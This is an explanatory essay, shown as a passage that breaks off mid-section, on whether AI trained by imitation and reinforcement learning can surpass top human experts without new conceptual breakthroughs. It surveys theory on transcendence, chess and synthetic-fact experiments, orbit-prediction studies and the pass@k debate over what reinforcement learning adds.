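# Whether AI can surpass the best human experts in a field without new conceptual breakthroughs

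## What the question asks and how present systems learn

Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn mostly from people. Developers train a large neural network on a very large amount of human writing and other data, then improve it by trial and error on tasks they set. Developers and outsiders alike are divided over whether this method can produce a system that surpasses the best human experts in a field, or whether that will take a new idea about how machines learn and reason.

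Sceptics argue that a system trained to copy people can become about as good as they are, but has nothing to copy beyond that point. David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation of human data "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error.

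The opposing side points to AI's past progress. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that three years after OpenAI called its models good at grade-school mathematics, the company announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda doubts that this trend can simply be extrapolated, because learning gets harder the more one already knows. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more impressed, describing the past decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome", but still finds two limits plausible: today's models stop learning once training ends, and they need a great deal of data to learn anything.

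Many of the people involved partly hold both positions. Silver and Sutton reject imitation as a route to superhuman ability, but they believe today's technology is a strong enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms. Both have since started companies based on that belief. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it is worth $5 billion. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab and, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, regards language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "one or two more big breakthroughs" are probably necessary, but also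 that known techniques still have plenty of room to improve. Hassabis was speaking of artificial general intelligence, which for him means every cognitive ability that humans have, up to Einstein's and Mozart's. Surpassing the best experts in one field requires much less, and a system could do it while failing at most other things.

### Which experts, and better in what sense

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of AI forecasts, found that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement among forecasters. But people with similar training who share both definitions and data still reach very different conclusions.

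A domain is a field of skill with recognised experts, such as Go, number theory, medical diagnosis or election forecasting. Its best experts are the strongest individual humans in it. A system is superhuman at a task if it does reliably better than the best experts on that task under stated conditions. Most standards in common use are well below this. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a baseline drawn from a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The evaluation group METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), timed skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI could surpass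 "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, a standard that leaves out the best experts.

Percentile thresholds also fall a little short of the best human experts. A widely used scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises, calls a system "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. In a profession of 100,000 people, about a thousand are at or above the virtuoso threshold. Only the scale's top level, which requires outperforming all humans, corresponds to "superhuman" as defined here.

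The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* tried to measure the gap between ordinary experts and the best by adding groups of people to a statistical model that ranks AI systems and tests on one scale of difficulty. On technical and scientific tests, the model put the average human at 0.55, the domain expert at 2.54 and the top performer at 4.53, so the gap between expert and top performer is as large as the gap between average human and expert. The figures are shaky because most groups had only two to four test scores, but they suggest that a system that has just matched experts may be only halfway from the average human to the top performer.

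AI can be compared with the best team equipped with tools, as well as with the typical professional or the best individual, and the same result can mean different things in each comparison. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to MIT, split them into eight teams and gave each team four and a half hours, with internet access, to work on 23 problems from its FrontierMath test. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% and the best team about 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the best. The teams combined solved 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. This combined figure slightly overstates how well the humans did relative to the model, because it gives them up to eight attempts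 at each problem and the model one. It may also understate what humans can do, since no team had a specialist in every area.

Contests in other fields have the same ambiguity. In the data-science competition of the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), three AI coding agents placed 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 teams, ahead of most of the field but well behind the leading teams in every domain. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that recent studies usually use "superforecaster level" to refer to the pooled predictions of a group of experts, though the term sounds like a claim about one gifted person.

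Few evaluators have tried to compare AI directly with the best individual human. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, comes fairly close. It hired 24 researchers with direct experience of the tasks, paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems. The score to beat on each task is the best human attempt, but as few as two people attempted a given task, so someone else in the world may well be better at it.

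Some definitions set a higher bar. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of humans. The AI Futures Project requires a system's lead over the best humans to be twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could be superhuman in one domain and fall far short of both definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the benchmark at all. It maintains that human scores are a poor guide to where AI is going, and that developers should measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task. That measure may be useful to developers, but it does not show whether the best experts are still ahead.

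"Better" also needs a definition. A system can have a higher average score than an expert and still fail more often on the cases that matter, or it can match the expert and only be faster or cheaper. Speed alone does not impress people for long. Calculators have outdone people at arithmetic for decades, but the machine-learning researcher Varoquaux observes that we do not call this superintelligence, probably because humans specified all the rules. Costs also change quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years.

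The choice of measure matters most for reliability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a single attempt from the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts, and measures the difference over 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5. Each doubling of the number of attempts tends to add roughly the same amount to the share solved at least once. One success in 32 attempts is enough for a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, but it is of little use to a doctor who can't tell which of 32 conflicting diagnoses is right.

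Long tasks make the problem worse, and this is the basis of one argument that a new idea is needed. In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024) consider a chain of *k* reasoning steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε. The whole chain succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, or approximately exp(−*k*ε). With one error in a hundred steps, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. They conclude that matching top experts takes a new kind of reasoner, one that tests each step on enough examples to make ε as low as the task requires. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Human experts also make errors, and they complete long projects because they catch many of them. We need experiments to find out how much of this a system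 trained by present methods can do.

### Two meanings of "breakthrough"

In this dispute, a conceptual breakthrough is a new principle of how AI systems learn or reason. More computing power does not count, and neither do refinements of existing techniques. Genewein and colleagues cite the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of a breakthrough, and contrast it with the many small improvements that account for most of the measured gains in efficiency.

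People also use "breakthrough" for a new idea that an AI system produces inside a domain, such as a new theory in physics. Hassabis has this sense in mind when he says that coming up with an important conjecture is much harder than solving one. So does the sociologist of science Harry Collins in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond human reach, in what he calls a closed space, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned the data. His example is BACON, a 1980s program whose admirers credited it with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, but Kepler first had to settle what counted as data. Collins thinks such work belongs to communities of scientists who invent new language together.

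The two meanings are easy to confuse because they are related. Having new ideas is a large part of being a leading theoretical physicist, so a system that never had any could not be superhuman in that field, and its failure would be some evidence that present methods lack something necessary. In Go, by contrast, a system only has to win. But a system trained entirely by familiar methods might well produce a new idea in number theory, and that would count against the sceptics because it would have required no new principle of machine learning.

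Even with the definition settled, it can be hard to say whether a given step was a breakthrough. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the habits that led to correct answers. The model can be seen as a refinement, because its parts were not new. Researchers had published "chain of thought", the technique of getting a model to write down its steps, in 2022, and "tree of thoughts", which searches among alternative steps, in 2023. Reinforcement learning had produced strong backgammon programs decades earlier.

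The results of o1 looked like more than a refinement of known techniques. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a similar model, reported that it had not taught the model how to solve problems, and that good strategies had emerged from rewards for success. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the change both ways. They present o1 and its relatives as following from chain of thought and tree of thoughts, but they also liken the change to the difference between instinctive and reflective thinking in people, which sounds like a new principle. Someone who counts o1 as a breakthrough can argue that progress stalls without a fresh idea every few years, while someone who counts it as a refinement can argue that the known techniques could achieve far more than the sceptics supposed.

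### How a present system is made and run

Training for long reasoning is now routine and belongs among present methods. Developers pretrain large neural networks on human data, train them further by reinforcement learning, and run them with extra computing time, tools and several agents. Human ability can limit a system's performance at some of these stages but hardly does at others.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect text, computer code and other data, and cut the text into words or fragments of words. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment. The training program compares this prediction with what the human author wrote, and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make the real continuation a little more probable. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts, styles of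 argument and a good deal of practical skill.

A human ceiling is most plausible for systems that learn by imitating human text, because their target is whatever people wrote. Silver and Sutton add that the best human data is running out and does not include theorems nobody has proved. But people write down many things they cannot predict, so a perfect imitator would have to know more than they do. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of a model that has to predict the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, the astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. Working out how Mars moves would improve the model's predictions. The same text concedes that this is a point of principle, and that whether modern networks and training can produce such a model is a separate question.

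Next, developers make the raw predictor useful by training it on answers that experts have written. They also ask people to rate its own answers and train it towards the ones that the raters prefer. Silver and Sutton see an "impenetrable ceiling" in this kind of rating, because a strategy gets no reward if the rater fails to appreciate it. The limit is what raters can recognise, which is often more than they can do themselves. Many people can follow a clever proof that they would never have found. The limit is still serious where good and bad answers look alike until years later.

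In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program replaces the human judge. These are tasks whose answers a program can mark reliably and with little computation, such as writing a formal proof or software with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. This process doesn't depend on how good the best mathematician is, but it requires a checker and a model that sometimes succeeds, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

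Varoquaux thinks the real limit is that trial and error needs rapid experiments, which are possible in games and formal mathematics but not in most of life. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of usable signals, such as exam results, profits, heart rates and the measured strength of materials. These signals exist, but many arrive slowly. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, played tens of millions of games against itself, but nobody can run that many courses of medical treatment to see which patients recover.

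After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. They can give it more computing time per question, so that it can reason at greater length or make several attempts, from which it or a checking program selects one. They can also give it tools, such as web search and code execution. A program called a scaffold supplies the tools and organises the steps. It may also run several copies of the model as a team, with some proposing and others criticising. None of these methods directly limits the model to human performance, but people often design the scaffold, and a poor division of labour can hold a good model back. When Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a sceptic would call such additions tricks, Hassabis said that he was very interested in hybrid systems, and that AlphaGo had itself combined a neural network with a separate search procedure.

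Kantrowitz's other complaint was that a model can look something up and then not remember it. Human experts learn from every case they handle for thirty or forty years, whereas a model with fixed weights starts each task with only what it learned in training and whatever notes the scaffold has kept. Hassabis said in January 2026 that learning which changes the model itself as it works "has not been cracked yet", and put it on his list of likely breakthroughs. Sutton's new company is devoted to the problem. One of the main obstacles is that networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, which he considers "totally curable". For now, developers add knowledge in the next round of training, a process that *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes as piecemeal and laborious.

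## Theory: whether a learner can outdo the people it learns from

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea that a learner cannot outdo the people it imitates into a short proof, then shows a way round it. The paper considers a group of experts answering questions, such as what to play in a given chess position, and a model that learns only to reproduce their answers. Each answer has a quality score, which the model never sees. The paper defines transcendence as the model achieving a higher average score than every expert in the group.

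### Why a perfect copy is only average

Suppose there are *k* experts, and each is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. Training by prediction pushes the model to give each answer the probability with which it turns up in the data. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model's probabilities would be exactly the average of the experts':

model(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [expert₁(*y* | *x*) + … + expertₖ(*y* | *x*)]

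Here expert₁(*y* | *x*) is the probability that expert 1 gives answer *y* to question *x*. To get anyone's expected score, we multiply the score of each possible answer by the probability of giving it, and add up the results. The model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their expected scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, a model that imitates them perfectly scores 60. More data or a larger network would not help, because the proof already assumes no limit on either.

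The proof also assumes that the model draws its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, and that all the experts answer each kind of question equally often. Real systems need not meet these assumptions, and if either one fails, the model can sometimes outperform its teachers.

### Outvoting the experts

Developers often run models at a low sampling temperature, which favours the most likely answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

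Suppose an expert knows the right answer to every question but, through carelessness, picks at random among ten options 40% of the time. The expert is right 64% of the time, 60% from knowledge and 4% from lucky guesses, and gives each of the nine wrong answers 4% of the time. A model that imitates this expert perfectly also scores 64% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it scores about 97%, and if it always chooses the most likely answer, it is always right.

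Zhang and colleagues prove that this works no matter how careless such an expert is, as long as some answers come from knowledge. An expert who guessed 99% of the time would still choose the right option 10.9% of the time and each wrong one 9.9%. In practice, a model would need a lot of data to detect such a small difference.

With several experts, a low temperature works like a majority vote, which can be right even when each expert is usually wrong. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 45% of the time, and the other 55% of the time each gives a particular wrong answer, different from the other's. In the average of the two, the right answer has 45% and each wrong answer has 27.5%, so a model that always picks the most likely answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always picking the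 most likely answer would beat that teacher.

A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share. If 55% of the answers in the data express the same misconception and 45% are correct, an imitator at temperature 1 is right 45% of the time, and one at a very low temperature is almost never right. Silver and Sutton write that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago in terms of spirits. A poll of people at the time would only have confirmed the error. People got past those ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

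How much voting can improve on the best experts therefore depends on why they still make mistakes. Voting can remove errors like a grandmaster's blunder in the last seconds of a game, but it wouldn't help a mathematician who can't prove an open conjecture, because carelessness isn't the reason for the failure. Zhang and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why their chess models overtook weak players but not somewhat stronger ones. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone 2000. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

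### Choosing specialists and combining what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways an imitator can outdo its sources. In one, "skill selection", the model answers each question as the relevant specialist would. This becomes possible once we drop the assumption that every expert writes equally often about every topic.

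If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on an exam split equally between the two fields. If both wrote equally often about both subjects, their imitator would score 60% too. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text about cryptography, the imitator is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time in each field. It then beats both of them on the exam, even without a low temperature.

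For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that an imitator can beat both in this way only if

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0

where *r* is an expert's expected score on a question, *g* is the probability that an answer to that question in the data comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. Put simply, people have to write more about the things they are better at. Where they do, selection can overcome a widespread misconception, because the people who hold it mostly leave the subject to others. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an earlier analysis along the same lines, points out that the condition sometimes fails. On conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the people who talk most may well be the least accurate.

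Skill selection is much less impressive within a single field. The imitator beats the lawyer on the whole exam, but on the law questions it scores 84% to the lawyer's 90%. A low temperature might make up the difference if the lawyer's mistakes are random, but selection alone can at best copy the right person. Cunningham separates four standards for a system's error: it may be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answers, the error of the best single person, or the error of whoever is best on each question. He thinks imitation can easily meet the first three by reducing noise and combining different people's specialist knowledge. The fourth requires something more, and it matters most if the test covers many fields and the claim is about the best experts in each.

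"Skill generalisation" can produce answers that none of the experts knew. Suppose one person knows which factory makes a certain component, and another knows which mine supplies that factory. Neither knows which mine the component depends on, but a model that has learned from both could work it out. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when the model represents both people's knowledge in a common form and learning to combine facts is simpler than memorising every combination. With 1,000 things and 10 kinds of relation between them, there are at most 10,000 single facts to learn but as many as 100,000 two-step combinations. A learner that favours simple solutions may therefore store the single facts and a general rule for chaining them.

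The training data must also contain enough varied examples of facts being combined, and in their experiments with invented facts, this route was the hardest of the three. Writing out the intermediate step made it easier. Once the model has named the factory, each remaining step is something one of the experts knew, so the problem becomes one of selection again. Cunningham's example is translating between two languages when no living person speaks both. He thought this was possible in principle but knew of no confirmed case.

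Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", the ability sceptics most doubt, in which a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do. However, discovery is hard to separate from combination. Every step in a formal proof follows known rules, so one could describe the proof of a new theorem as a very long combination of familiar moves. Finding such a proof is hard because there are far too many combinations to try, and human text gives little guidance about which of them lead to a theorem that nobody has proved.

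### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Tycho Brahe's notebooks are one case in which predicting a text would take more knowledge than writing it did. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a starker one. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A model predicting the primes from their product would have to factor it, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to succeed at this, but the example shows that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

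There are many less contrived cases. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen, though some may be impossible for any predictor to foresee. Much of the chess on the internet comes from engines that play far better than any human, so a model could predict those games better if it learned to play at the engines' level. Writers also spend hours revising a paragraph that a model has to predict one word at a time, with limited computation for each word.

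Even if a model acquires such an ability, its answers may not show it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to reproduce that person's mistakes. The audience hears the mistakes even if she is less prone to error herself. Cunningham suggests a way to draw out the hidden knowledge. Suppose a model has learned a pattern in the movement of Venus that no astronomer has noticed. If it is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as a human astronomer would. But if it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is the planet's actual position on that date.

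All this concerns what the training goal rewards, which may be very different from what training achieves. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, critics objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky claimed only that the incentive to improve does not stop at human level. Both points are correct, just as a high-jump competition would reward a five-metre jump even though nobody can jump that high.

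Planetary motion has become a test of the difference. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes, in a note to its Brahe example, that models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The note refers to work like *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions in solar systems it had not seen.

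They then tested whether the model had learned the law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples produced five different wrong formulas, three of which did not include distance. When they used a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the search found the correct law every time.

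Similar models trained on the board game Othello suggest what went wrong. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the list of legal moves unchanged. The model had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. Likewise, if a model already predicts orbits to within a tiny error, learning the law of gravity would improve its predictions very little.

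Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues gave their model continuous coordinates instead, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. Given 100 past positions, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. Given only two, it developed an internal representation of force that matched Newton's law almost exactly.

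The ellipse-fitting model stayed accurate further into the future because its estimates were less sensitive to noise. Selecting only for accuracy during training would therefore have favored the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for scientific understanding, and speculate that only a model that has the underlying mechanism can work in situations very unlike its training data.

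These experiments are a counterexample to the idea that accurate prediction always brings deeper understanding, though the models were small and had learned only about orbits, so we can't infer from them what a large language model would do. The changes that produced Newtonian forces were modest adjustments to a standard network, well short of a new principle of learning. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more than that, and they had to know about force to look for it inside the model. A scientist studying an unknown law would have neither advantage, though they could try many designs and see which generalised best.

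### Learning from results

A system that learns from the results of its own actions does not have to find superhuman ability in human text. People can still provide the reward, but it matters whether they judge an action in advance or report its result. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. The expert would mark down an excellent recipe that looked wrong, but the person who ate the cake would not.

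Even with a reward based on opinion, a system may produce better work than people do. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on human ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may not be fair, since the writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters were told to look for.

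A system that is no longer bounded by human performance still has to find a way to exceed it. Trial and error can only strengthen successes that have already occurred, and the first ones can take a huge number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed for one success is 1/*p*. When *p* is one in a million, the average is a million attempts, but there is a 37% chance that the first million all fail, and it takes about three million to be 95% sure of at least one success. A million attempts take less than twelve days if each takes one second on a computer, but about 19,000 years if each is a week-long laboratory experiment, or 19 years with a thousand laboratories working at once.

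Success rates this low are common on long tasks. If a system gets each step right a quarter of the time, it completes a ten-step task about once in a million attempts. If pretraining on human examples raises the chance of getting each step right to a half, the success rate for the whole task rises to about one in a thousand, and the first reward comes about a thousand times sooner. This is why even people who think imitation has a ceiling still find it valuable. Marking each step separately helps even more. A system that gets each step right a quarter of the time, and can retry a step until it passes, needs about four attempts per step, or forty in all. But somebody then has to know what a good step looks like, which may again require human judgement.

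Some tasks are well suited to this kind of training because their solutions are much easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a sudoku puzzle and a large website, which a team of engineers may take years to build but anyone can quickly see is working. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), says that to practice a task, a system must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward from an automatic process.

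These requirements suggest which fields AI will master first. Formal mathematics meets all of them, and so does much programming, although a program can pass every test and still contain a bug that nobody thought to test for. Election results are unambiguous, but a forecaster can't rerun an election and has to wait years for the next one. Scientists may still disagree decades later about whether a research question was a good choice. Karpathy therefore expects progress to be "jagged". He expects AI to improve rapidly on checkable tasks, possibly beyond the top experts, and more slowly on creative and strategic work or on tasks that depend on context and common sense.

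Where this kind of practice is impossible, Karpathy thinks developers must fall back on imitation or hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Neither the averaging proof nor the arithmetic of rewards shows how far those skills will carry over. A model that has learned to catch its own mistakes in algebra might also get better at catching them in a medical diagnosis or a legal argument, where no program can check the answer, if the mistakes have enough in common.

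## Controlled experiments: what imitation and reinforcement learning add

Chess is convenient for testing whether an imitator can overtake its teachers, because both can be rated on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained three networks to predict the next character in a game's written record. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and the third up to 1500.

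The networks were small and were not shown the board, the rules or any player's rating. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. Each played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

At a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always plays its most likely move, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A 1500-rated player can expect to take more than 90% of the points against a 1000-rated opponent. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. At temperature 1, none of the networks did, as the averaging proof predicts.

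The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the network with the weakest teachers and compared the moves it made at the low temperature with those it would have made at temperature 1. The low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the network was avoiding blunders that most of its teachers would have avoided.

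Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players differ less from one another, so a vote has less to correct. They measured how much people's moves varied in positions that came up more than a hundred times. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500. The measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The two successful networks stopped at about the same level despite having different teachers, so a simpler explanation may be that 1500 was close to the best a small network could do blindfold.

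In *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell takes the result as evidence that these models pool what people know and do not reason for themselves. He writes that the effect disappears with "really good chess players", but the strongest players imitated in this experiment were hobbyists rated 1500, more than a thousand points below the leading grandmasters. Still, the gain shrank from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing as the teachers improved, and if that pattern continues, a network trained on grandmasters' games would gain little from voting.

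### Invented experts and invented facts

With real players, researchers can't control which mistakes the teachers share. Abreu and colleagues therefore invented both the experts and the facts. They kept the structure of Wikidata, a public database, but replaced its names with fictional ones so that the facts could not have appeared in a language model's pretraining data. Each simulated expert had its own copy of the database with some facts changed. The changes were plausible. For example, a country might be replaced with another country, but never with a person. The experts then wrote short paragraphs based on their copies, and the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on those paragraphs.

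In the test of voting, each expert knew a fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the test sentences correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. The wrong answers varied this much because Abreu and colleagues chose each expert's errors independently. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks probably share more of their errors.

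To test skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the whole. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about the areas they knew. It fell as the experts wrote more often about other areas.

Combining facts was much harder. The model, a version of Meta's Llama with a billion weights, had to chain a fact known to one expert with a fact known only to another. It had learned almost all the single facts and had seen 80,000 examples of chains whose two facts belonged to the same expert. Yet it answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, while guessing from which names occur together would have scored 20%. Rewording the training text raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to more than 60%, though it still got many questions wrong.

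### Counting what a model can do in many attempts

Today's leading models learn to use such steps well largely through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but researchers disagree about what this training adds. It may give a model new abilities, or it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In the second case, pretraining on human data would still limit what the model can do.

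The usual way to tell these apart is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256. Researchers compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to its "base model", the same model before that training. If the trained model solves more problems when given one attempt at each, but not when given several hundred, the training has probably just made rare successes common.

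When both get many attempts at each problem, a trained model can even solve fewer problems than its base model. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves half of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other half. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 63 of them and the trained model only 50.

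Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when it reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score on a single attempt from 26% to 43% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

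With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 difficult school-level problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that reinforcement learning had selected among lines of reasoning the base model could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise the model's score at every value of *k*.

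This would be a serious limit, but it is set by the base model's rarest successes, which need not match the level of the best human experts. If a base model could prove a difficult theorem once in a thousand attempts, training it to succeed nine times in ten might let it surpass every living mathematician without adding anything it could not already do. Yue and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to current training methods, and suggest that better exploration, or practice over many rounds of interaction, might change the result.

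### Problems the base model never solves

A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* that the training had been too short. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even in a great many attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings. On its account, early training concentrates on answers the model already favours and may narrow its range, while longer training leads it to explore and can widen the range again.

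Yang (2026) is more sceptical in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which compares 20 published models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they were trained from. Each model had eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem, with a limit on the length of its answers. Yang divided the change in each score into three parts: finishing before the limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach". Reach counts the problems that the trained model solved but the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the problems where the reverse happened.

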